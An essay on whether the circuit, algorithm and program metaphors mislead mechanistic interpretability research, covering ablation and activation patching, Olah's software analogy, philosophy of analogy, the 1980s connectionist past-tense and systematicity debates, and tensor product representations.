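# Whether the circuit and program metaphors mislead interpretability research

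## What researchers mean by circuits, algorithms and programs in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Much of its vocabulary comes from computing. Researchers look for "circuits" in a network, try to recover the "algorithm" that training produced, and compare the network's weights to a compiled program whose source code is missing. Engineers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so nobody designed the network to contain circuits or algorithms. Using these terms therefore involves a guess about what training tends to produce, and the guess may be right for some networks, or some parts of a network, and wrong for others.

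### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. An input such as an image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies this list, x, by a grid of weights, W, adds a list of further constants, b, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer's output is ReLU(Wx + b). This output is the input to the next layer. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes at some internal point, and it changes with the input. A neuron is a single position in such a list.

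Training usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples, and repeats this many times.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. As the vector at each position passes through the layers, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks add to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores the current token against itself and the tokens before it, then adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. An MLP block is a small network of the kind described above and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the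 final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory, with attention heads writing to and reading from particular subspaces. The computing vocabulary is therefore already present in the description of the architecture. Heads write to the stream by vector addition, and although they may well end up using separate subspaces, addition doesn't reserve a subspace for one item or prevent two components from adding to the same one.

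### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can change any number inside a running network, so they can test a claim about a part by interfering with that part. For example, a researcher might suspect that one attention head matters when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

In the simplest test, ablation, researchers remove the head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, then check whether the probability of "Paris" drops. A drop means the head contributed something, but it is harder to tell what. Networks often spread a piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes, which, as Millière and Buckner point out, makes the effects of local damage difficult to trace. The head might have supplied a fact about France, or it might have kept the running sum within the range that later layers were trained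 on.

Activation patching replaces a component's contribution instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on the France prompt and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the Germany run but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carried information that differs between the two prompts, and the rest of the network used it.

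In a made-up example, the score for "Paris" is 4 points higher than the score for "Berlin" in the France run and 4 points lower in the Germany run. If the patch raises the difference from −4 to +1, it has restored 5 of the 8 points, or about 63 per cent.

This design misses any component that has the same activation in both runs, however much the answer depends on it. A head that detects that the question is about capitals could be such a component. A successful patch also doesn't show what the component carried, since either "France" or "Paris" would produce the same result. Patching the component's activation into a prompt about Germany's main language would help to distinguish the two, because a component that carries the country should push the answer towards French.

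### Three things that people call a circuit

In electronics, a circuit is a set of parts joined by conducting paths. Computer science has an idealised version called the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute a fixed logical function of their input bits. Two gates can add two bits. An XOR gate gives the sum digit (1 if exactly one input is 1) and an AND gate gives the carry (1 if both are). The circuit diagram shows every connection that carries a signal, so anyone who has it can work out the output for every input.

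Neuroscientists use "circuit" more loosely, for a group of connected neurons that perform some function. In the knee-jerk reflex, a sensory neuron in the thigh muscle excites the motor neurons that contract that muscle and, through a neuron in between, inhibits those of the opposing muscle. Physiologists had no design to start from, so they worked the circuit out from anatomy, recordings and lesions. Its neurons also receive signals from elsewhere in the nervous system, so where the circuit ends depends partly on what one wants to explain.

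The term "circuit", as interpretability researchers use it, comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of neurons). One circuit in the study detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of the image region and from wheel detectors at the bottom.

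They modeled this work mostly on biology. They called it a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning" and took the term "circuit motif", for a pattern that recurs across many circuits, from systems biology. But they also reported circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR over visual features, and wrote that one can read algorithms off the weights, which is how people talk about Boolean circuits. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) resembles a Boolean circuit only for some inputs. It is a perfect AND gate when a and b are each 0 or 1, but inputs of 0.7 and 0.9 give 0.6, which no Boolean gate outputs, and inputs of 3 and 0 give 2, a strong response with one input absent. Whether "AND" is a fair name for such a neuron depends on the values its inputs take in practice, which have to be measured.

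The meaning of "circuit" has also shifted since 2020. In work on transformers, the nodes are often whole attention heads or MLP blocks, and Millière and Buckner define a circuit as a subgraph that implements some specific behaviour. Any selection of nodes and edges is a subgraph, so researchers need evidence from interventions like ablation and patching to show that a particular subgraph implements the behaviour.

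### The comparison with a compiled program

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a procedure for computing that function. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one can multiply by repeated addition or by long multiplication. A program is an algorithm written out for a machine to run. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one way to think about networks is that their parameters "implement neural algorithms", with different parts of the network learning different steps. The paper describes the same three stages for reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a network: break it into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses.

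Chris Olah made the comparison most explicitly in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), where he called it "quite a deep analogy" and paired the two sides as follows.

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
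| Program state, or memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

A program binary is the string of machine instructions that a compiler produces from human-written source code. It does nothing until a processor, or a virtual machine (software that imitates one), executes it. Similarly, a file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into the right architecture, which determines what gets multiplied and added, and in what order. A running program stores intermediate results in memory, and a network's activations are its intermediate results. A reader learns little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse-engineering a binary sees only memory, so they have to work out which stretches of it form one variable, and then what that variable means. Olah thinks interpretability researchers face an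 almost identical problem with activations, and that solving it is arguably "the central task".

Olah takes the analogy seriously because people can understand programs even though programs, like neural networks, have too many possible inputs to list. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different ten-token texts, so nobody will ever understand a language model by listing what it does. People can understand a program because its code gives what Olah calls a "non-exponential description" of its behaviour. For example, a few lines of code can sort any list. Weights are a finite description too, so perhaps people can learn to read them. Other approaches avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining a network's behaviour only near one input.

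This argument shows only that a description of manageable length exists, namely the weights themselves, which number in the hundreds of billions in the largest models Olah had in mind. It gives no reason to expect a much shorter description, and Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. He thinks modularity makes a system easier to understand but isn't necessary for understanding it. A system without modularity is like a program written as one giant function, which is unpleasant to read but much easier to understand than a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables.

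In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, the computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) compares neural networks with ordinary programs by looking at what people do with each. Both execute in nearly the same way, as a long deterministic sequence of instructions applied to data, but people construct, understand and verify them differently. Petricek notes that it should be possible to find someone who knows, or once knew, why a given line of an ordinary program is there, whereas explaining a single weight would require going back through the whole of training.

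Reverse engineering a compiled program means recovering source code that somebody wrote. The compiler discards the names of variables, but the variables existed, and the reverse engineer's answer is right or wrong by comparison with that source code. A trained network has no such source code, so researchers who attribute an algorithm to it have to justify the claim by showing that the algorithm predicts what the network does.

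### How to judge a borrowed vocabulary

Every analogy fails somewhere, so finding a difference between networks and programs tells us little about whether the comparison is misleading. In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed a more useful way to assess analogies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between two systems, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of everything known about the familiar system that may or may not hold for the other one. Hesse's example was billiard balls as a model of gas molecules. Both move and collide (positive), and billiard balls have colours while molecules do not (negative). Researchers could get new ideas about molecules from the properties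 nobody had yet checked (neutral).

Programs and neural networks both run step by step on digital machines, so this feature belongs to the positive analogy between them. Human authorship belongs to the negative analogy, because people write programs but don't write the computations a network learns. Variables, modules and a compact algorithm were initially part of the neutral analogy, meaning that researchers didn't know whether networks shared them with programs. Most experimental work on circuits is in effect an attempt to find out.

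Hesse also set conditions on when an analogy supports a new conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one condition is that the feature to be carried over must be causally connected to the similarities already known. Olah says a program's memory divides neatly into variables because programmers find simple layouts easier to think about and because hardware handles whole bytes more efficiently. The first reason doesn't apply to a neural network, because no programmer chose its layout. The hardware reason has a partial counterpart, because functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to line features up with neurons. The analogy therefore only partly supports the expectation that networks have readable variables. The evidence is also mixed. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at one orientation, but it also has a neuron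 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Some metaphors do more than suggest hypotheses. In his 1979 essay *Metaphor and theory change*, Richard Boyd called metaphors theory-constitutive when scientists use them to state claims they cannot adequately paraphrase in literal terms. Calling an atom a miniature solar system is only a teaching aid, which a physicist can drop without loss. But Boyd thought psychologists used the metaphor of the brain as a computer to formulate their theories. Scientists leave such a metaphor open-ended on purpose, because they do not yet know in which respects it holds and their research is meant to find out. In his reply, *Metaphor in science*, Thomas Kuhn agreed at least that a metaphor neither presupposes nor supplies a list of the relevant similarities.

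"Circuit" and "feature" look theory-constitutive in this sense. Olah admits that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to give, but argues that this is not necessarily bad. Boyd's account gives his view some support, since a field may use a term productively before anyone can define it. That support holds only if the term turns out to refer to something.

In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought the lines in atomic spectra were like the tones of a tuning fork, and they searched for the frequency patterns that a vibrating body would produce. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers collect the kind of data that fit it. Sullivan-Clarke adds in *Scientific Practice and Analogical Reasoning* that scientific communities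 are often unaware of the analogies behind their research. Interpretability researchers have made theirs explicit in a table, but their methods could still entrench them, because a procedure that searches for the best subgraph for a task will return one whether or not the network has a distinct part for that task.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained more bluntly about names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He wrote that AI programmers would call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then feel that they had written a program that understands. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he called this "merely begging the question" and recommended that they name the loop G0034 instead, then see whether they could still convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that Melanie Mitchell,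 another AI researcher, later revived.

McDermott's test is easy to apply to the curve detectors of Olah and colleagues. If they are renamed "G0034", much of the evidence for what they do remains. Images optimised to excite these neurons contain curves. Synthetic curves excite them only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners excite them only weakly. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow their explanation, the artificial neurons behaved much like the originals. A reader who saw this evidence without the original name would probably still call them curve detectors. A label based on a handful of inputs that strongly activated a unit would have weaker support, because those inputs don't show what else activates the unit or what its output does.

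### Five assumptions that come with the words

The terms "circuit", "algorithm" and "program" carry at least five assumptions, and some can be true when others are false. A multiplication table stored entry by entry has separate, readable parts but no rule and no short description. A deliberately scrambled program may follow one short algorithm even though its memory is unreadable. Evidence for one assumption is therefore weak evidence for the others.

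A circuit diagram implies that the parts it shows are separable from the rest of the network, so that they produce the behaviour and the other parts can be ignored. Researchers call the match between a proposed circuit and the full network the circuit's faithfulness, and they check it both in normal running and under intervention. Evidence against separability would include a circuit that stops producing its behaviour when everything else is ablated, a behaviour that continues after its circuit is removed, or a circuit whose removal damages many unrelated abilities just as badly. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates for separable parts, but Sharkey and colleagues give a reason for caution, noting that both tend to respond to several unrelated things.

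The program metaphor assumes that a network has readable variables. A program stores a quantity where other steps can look it up. The equivalent in a network would be a set of activations that represents, say, the country in a question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that "feature" can mean either the internal component that represents something or the property in the world that it represents. The assumption concerns the link between the two. If it holds, swapping the activations for "France" with those for "Germany" should change every answer that depends on the country and leave the other answers alone. It would count against the assumption if no such swap worked, or if one worked only because the method of locating the variable was flexible enough to find one anywhere. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features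 than it has dimensions, makes variables harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

People speak of "the" algorithm that a network implements, as if there were exactly one to recover. Finding two different algorithms that passed all the same intervention tests on the same network would undermine this assumption. A milder form of the problem arises with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list of candidates. Depending on the settings the experimenter chooses, one feature can split into several finer ones, and researchers lack a principled way to pick the correct list. Williams and colleagues argue that this need not be a failure. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without asking which is the true decomposition, and a network may likewise allow several descriptions that suit different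 purposes. If they are right, interpretability research can continue without assuming a single algorithm, but researchers can't claim to have found what a network is "really" computing.

Researchers hope to find an explanation much shorter than the network's weights. They can test whether one exists for a given behaviour by checking how an explanation's accuracy changes with its length. The assumption holds if a short account captures nearly all of the behaviour and further detail adds little. It fails if every gain in accuracy requires another long list of exceptions, until the explanation is about as big as the network. Even for curve detectors, Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. Those weights could be noise, or they could account for a good part of what the network does.

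**Combination by rule.** The assumption is that a network handles familiar parts in new arrangements because it applies the same operation to whatever fills each place. The instruction y = x + 5, for example, works for any number in x, including numbers the programmer never tried. Philosophers call a similar tie between mental abilities systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". A model that handled each part on its own, and common combinations, but failed on rare combinations of the same parts would count against the assumption. A single failure would not be enough, since people also lose track of long sentences whose grammar they know. Stronger evidence would be accuracy that depended on how often a particular combination had appeared in training, even among equally difficult tasks.

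## The 1980s dispute over whether networks follow rules

In the 1980s, cognitive scientists argued over whether a network could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one. Defenders of symbolic AI, the mainstream view at the time, thought a mind applies rules to symbols, much as a computer runs a program. Connectionists thought networks of simple units could produce the same behaviour through weighted connections. Much of the argument concerned the English past tense, which has one dominant rule (add -ed) and about 180 verbs that break it.

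Young children often get "went" and "came" right at first, then start to say "goed" and "comed", and only later return to the correct forms. Children who learn a made-up verb such as "rick" also tend to say "ricked" for the past tense. They can't have copied these forms from adults, so many psychologists concluded that they had learned a rule.

### A network that learned the past tense

The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland offered another explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They trained a network to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense, with no rule stored anywhere. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape a rule can describe, although the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other and the wax doesn't contain the rule.

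The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight from every input to every output and no layer in between. Each unit stood for a combination of phonetic features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth. The "k", "ay" and "m" of "came" would switch on that unit and many others. The network had no other record of the order of the sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on some units that only nearly matched the verb, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to similar verbs.

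Each output unit summed the weights from the active input units to get a total, net. It then switched on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)), where θ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random the choice is. A separate procedure looked for the string of sounds that best fitted the active output units.

All the weights started at zero. In training, the network received a stem and its correct past tense. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the learning procedure raised the weights from all active inputs by 1 and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit was wrongly on, the procedure did the reverse. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 more passes through all 420.

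By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on these verbs, but before that it went through a stage like the children's. For roughly the first twenty passes after the new verbs were added, forms like "gived" scored higher than the correct irregular forms, which the network had been producing fairly well before.

A smaller network in the same chapter, with eight inputs and eight outputs, shows why more clearly. Its "rule of 78" applies to patterns with one active unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The output copies the first two and swaps the third, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated pairs accurately, but it can learn all 18 pairs that follow the rule, because what it learns from one pair helps with the others. Rumelhart and McClelland then made 1-4-7 an exception that stays as it is, which the network had to handle with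 the same weights as the rule. The network first learned the exception alongside a single regular pair. After ten passes through the full set, it was applying the rule to the exception, and after forty it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500, it was nearly always right.

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the full network on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. It got more than 90 per cent of the output features right, and it produced "wept" and "clung" correctly by analogy with verbs it had been trained on. Some of its errors, such as "catched" and "digged", were ones a child might make, but it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which a child probably wouldn't say.

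### What Pinker and Prince objected to

Pinker and Prince examined the model in detail in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) and counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs. For six of these, including "jump" and "soak", no answer was strong enough to count. Their method was harsh, because in 12 of the 24 cases the network's strong answers included the correct form as well as a wrong one. Rumelhart and McClelland, working from the same results, could report a strong correct answer for 60 of the 72. By either count, the network failed on verbs like "jump", which English-speaking adults can put in the past tense without difficulty.

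Pinker and Prince thought these failures had a common cause. The rule "add -ed to the stem" has a variable, the stem, so it applies whatever sounds the stem contains, just as y = x + 5 applies to any number. The network had nothing that stood for a stem in general, only links between particular sounds, so it could fail to produce a past tense for a new verb that shared too few features with the training verbs.

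The network also represented each word only by its sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", and no setting of the weights could reliably produce both. In baseball, a batter "flied out" and never "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly ball" and verbs made from nouns are regular. Speakers follow this pattern without being taught it, but the network couldn't, because the two meanings of "fly" gave it the same input.

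The network could also learn things that a model of people shouldn't be able to learn. No known language forms a past tense by reversing the sounds of the stem, but reversal was as easy to learn as leaving the stem unchanged. Both mappings needed one strong weight from each input unit, and they differed only in which output unit that weight led to.

Pinker and Prince's most damaging objection was to the training. The network started producing "gived" when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its training from 20 to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince checked records of several children's speech and found that regular verbs made up about half of their verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began, so the model had probably reproduced the children's errors for the wrong reason.

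The objection that the network lacked a variable matters more for interpretability than the objections about whether the network is a good model of a child, because it concerns what was inside the network.

### What later networks repaired

Later researchers fixed many of these problems. They added hidden layers, replaced the three-sound code and trained on more gradual mixtures of verbs. Some also gave the network information about meaning, which lets it tell "ring" from "wring". Pinker and Prince had already objected to that last change. If meaning helps choose the past tense, verbs with similar meanings should tend to have similar past tenses, but "hit", "strike" and "slap" become "hit", "struck" and "slapped".

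In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell revisited the debate using encoder–decoder networks, which read a word one sound at a time and then produce another word. These networks learned nearly all of their training verbs and inflected nearly all new regular verbs correctly, so the earlier failures on words like "jump" were not a limit on networks in general. In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues tested the same kind of network on invented verbs. How closely it matched people's choices varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and even the combined results matched those choices less well than an older rule-based model did.

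Human behavior was also less tidy than the rule account suggested. McClelland and Patterson compared both accounts' predictions with what researchers had observed. If people apply a rule to any stem, the verb's sound and meaning should not affect regular inflection, but both do. Children also acquire the regular pattern gradually, whereas the rule account predicted a sudden change. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it was unclear which side had won.

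Better performance doesn't settle the original question. An encoder–decoder network that adds -ed to almost any stem might have learned something very like a variable for the stem, or it might have learned a larger and smoother set of associations. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that a language model's good test scores are weak evidence about the mechanism behind them. People who infer from a model's fluent grammar that it has grammatical rules are repeating the inference that psychologists drew from "ricked", and Rumelhart and McClelland's objection to it still holds.

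### Whether a network is only an implementation

Even if a network does everything a rule predicts, one could say that the rule is the real explanation and the network is just the machinery that carries it out. Participants in the dispute often put this in terms from the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level specifies what function the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies how it represents the inputs and outputs, and the steps from one to the other. The implementational level specifies the physical machinery. A cash register, to use Marr's example, computes sums. It might do so with decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying, and it might use either gears or transistors.

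In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent applied these levels to a network model of memory by McClelland and Rumelhart. He argued that psychological theories belong at the computational level, while the claim that memories are spread over many connections is about implementation. If so, the network couldn't be an alternative to a psychological theory, just as a wiring diagram isn't an alternative to a description of what a program does.

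Rumelhart and McClelland replied in *Levels Indeed!* that Broadbent had skipped the middle level. Their model specified how a system represents information and what steps it takes, so it was a proposal about the algorithm. This seems right, because the past-tense network already had a separate implementation as a program that Rumelhart and McClelland ran on an ordinary computer. Pinker and Prince, who criticized the model, remarked that its deficiencies would be the same whether someone wrote the program in Fortran or C.

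But a network can still implement a symbolic algorithm, and Pinker and Prince gave a simple case. Set the weight from each input feature to the matching output feature to 1 and all other weights to 0. The rule "copy the input" then describes the network exactly, although no part of it looks up a written instruction. In their view, a rule can be real even if the system holds no written copy of it. They also objected to the honeycomb comparison, which they thought confused having no rules with having different rules from the ones proposed. Bees build hexagonal cells without knowing geometry, but that shows only that geometry is the wrong set of rules to attribute to them.

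Pinker and Prince distinguished three ways networks could relate to rules. First, networks might supply the basic operations from which familiar rules are built, which they called implementational connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued for this view in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, on the ground that thought has parts that recombine. Second, nothing in the network might correspond to the steps of a symbolic account, so rules would only be rough summaries. Third, a network might have definite, rule-like operations that no linguist would have guessed. Pinker and Prince put the past-tense network mostly in this third group, since one can restate it as a long list of rules that replace some triples of features with others.

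Current claims about algorithms in networks divide in much the same way. Olah's comparison of weights to a compiled program is implementational, because a correctly compiled program does exactly what its source code specifies. Researchers who expect a network to follow definite steps that no programmer would have chosen are closer to the third view. They can be right even if no familiar algorithm matches the network well.

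### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argued that rules are only approximately true of networks. He accepted that the weights play the role of a program, but he thought the units in that program stand for features much finer than the concepts people use. On his view, a concept such as "go" is a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. One can describe exactly how single units interact, but the interactions between whole patterns are complicated, and a description in terms of concepts will usually be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky wrote that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he was describing if networks turned out merely to implement exact and complete symbolic programs.

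He compared the relation to the one between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the flight of a baseball almost perfectly but fail for an electron in an atom. Quantum mechanics accounts for both, and it explains why Newton's laws work so well for baseballs. In the same way, the theory of the units should explain when a network follows a rule and when it doesn't.

Smolensky's example was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to a voltage when a resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and enough time, it always gave the answer that Ohm's law requires. If the question was inconsistent or the time too short, it broke the law and settled on an answer that satisfied as many of its constraints as it could. The network had only these "soft" constraints, but under good conditions their combined effect looked like a hard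 law.

On this view, the past-tense network produced "sept" for "sipped", by analogy with "slept" and "kept", through the same process that produced "walked". Someone who thinks the network implements a rule has to explain the error by adding something, such as noise or a separate memory for irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince did believe in a separate memory, at least in people. They also rejected the physics analogy, pointing out that nobody calls a program an approximate description of what a computer does, since the program and the circuit diagram are both exact descriptions at different levels.

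Both relations exist, since computers are an example of one and gases and baseballs are examples of the other. Which one holds for a given network depends on the errors the rule makes in predicting the network's behaviour. If those errors are small and patternless, the rule can be treated as exact with little loss of accuracy. If they follow a pattern that can be predicted from the weights but not from the rule, Smolensky's description is better. Showing that an algorithm explains most of a model's behaviour therefore doesn't settle which relation holds. The same question applies to the small weights that Olah and colleagues couldn't explain in their curve detectors, which on Smolensky's view may be part of how the detectors work.

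### Many propositions in the same weights

The philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). People ordinarily assume that beliefs are separate things with separate effects. In one of their examples, Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either could have made her go, but it makes sense to say that she went because of the e-mail.

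Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, to judge 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur" true or false. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and nobody could point to the part of the second that stored the extra proposition. Each weight helped to store many propositions, and the network used the same weights to judge all of them, so it seemed to make no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a given answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs in the ordinary sense. They granted that such a network might store propositions separately in some hidden way, but saw no reason to expect it.

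Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied with a counterexample in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). They argued that when several representations share the same units and weights, one can be causally active without all of them being active.

A made-up network with two inputs and one output shows how this is possible. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has to give 6 for the input (1, 1) and 2 for the input (1, −1). The weights (4, 2) produce both outputs, and each weight contributes to both. But (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 3), which gives 6 for the first input and 0 for the second, and (1, −1), which gives 0 and 2. Subtracting (1, −1) from the weights therefore erases the second association and leaves the first intact, so the two associations have separate causal roles even though they share both weights.

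The split is this clean because the two inputs are at right angles. When inputs overlap, the part of the weights that belongs to one association depends on what else the network has learned. Rumelhart and McClelland had already noticed this in their eight-unit network. They considered defining an association as the difference between the weights with and without it, and found that this difference changed with the other associations in the set. A network that stores more associations than it has inputs may allow no clean split.

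Some people now argue that a network can't have separate variables because each of its neurons responds to several unrelated things. This repeats Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument and has the same gap, since two features can share every neuron and still lie in different directions. But finding such a direction isn't enough to answer the argument. Millière and Buckner compare reading information out of a network's activations to looking at the ripples on a pond and working out which block letters someone threw in. The ripples carry the information, but the pond doesn't use it. Showing that a stored item has its own causal role requires an intervention. In Ramsey, Stich and Garon's first network, that would mean erasing "dogs have fur" and checking both that answer and the other 15.

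## Systematicity: whether networks combine parts by rule

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network judged each of its 16 propositions as a separate item. People's knowledge has more structure, since anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network can't explain this unless it implements a symbol-processing system. If they were right, and trained networks recombine familiar parts as people do, then the comparison between networks and programs is close to literally true.

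### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise is that thought is systematic in this way. They contrasted a speaker of English with someone who has memorised part of a phrase book and might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this in their grammar, although they do in their vocabulary, because one can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too, and were "prepared to bet" that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

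Linguists already had a similar argument, based on the claim that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that claim, since nobody understands more than a finite number, and most people get lost in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The new argument avoids these objections because it relies only on short, ordinary sentences.

The second premise is that structured symbols explain systematicity. On the view Fodor and Pylyshyn called Classical, a complex mental representation contains simpler ones as parts, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. Mental processes respond to this arrangement, so a process that turns "P and Q" into "P" works for any P and Q, however long. A mind that builds "John loves Mary" in this way already has everything it needs to build "Mary loves John", provided that "loves"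 means the same in both. Words in idioms don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

The third premise is a dilemma for networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The network makes the right inference, but the "A&B" node has no parts. Only its label does, and the network would run the same way under any other label. A network with this link could also just as easily lack one from "C&D" to "C", so on this option systematicity would be an accident. Breaking the nodes up into features doesn't help if one feature stands for John-as-lover and another for John-as-loved, because a network could likewise have one without the other.

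The other option is a network with structured representations and processes that respond to their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, but thought they would only implement a Classical system, as a computer's circuitry implements its programs.

This second option would vindicate much of the program metaphor, because networks would contain the variables and operations that researchers look for. Fodor and Pylyshyn even objected to the word "metaphor", since they thought it lets people avoid defending a claim as a hypothesis. Like Pinker and Prince, they thought that a Classical system must have explicit symbols for its rules to act on, but that the rules themselves need not be explicit. Interpretability researchers therefore need to find a representation that has the two names as parts, and show that its structure affects what the network does next. They don't need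 to find a stored instruction such as "the first name is the lover".

This would vindicate only the assumptions that networks have readable variables and combine parts by rule, because a Classical system can be as long and tangled as any other program.

The argument is also about people. A language model may not be systematic, and the dilemma doesn't apply to a network that isn't. Even for people, the first premise is less secure than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (Hadley, 1996) cites evidence that children in the early stages of learning a language lack the stronger forms of systematicity. Tim van Gelder and Lars Niklasson pointed out in 1994 that most adults can infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" when the subject is familiar, but do far worse when the problem is stated in abstract terms. A process that responded only to structure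 would do equally well on both.

### Storing a sentence as a sum

Smolensky thought a network could have structured representations without merely implementing a symbolic program. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he proposed the tensor product representation, which divides a structure into roles, such as lover and loved, and fillers, such as John and Mary. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The sum of these bindings represents the whole structure.

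Take John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1), with lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). The bindings for "John loves Mary" are:

- John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary as loved: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Their sum is (4, −2, 3, 1). The same steps give (4, 2, 3, −1) for "Mary loves John", so the two sentences get different vectors. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary gives (4, 3) in both cases, which loses who loves whom.

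To find the lover, we split (4, −2, 3, 1) into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). We then take the dot product of each pair with the lover vector and divide by 2, the lover vector's dot product with itself. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or John. Using the loved vector instead gives (3, 1), or Mary.

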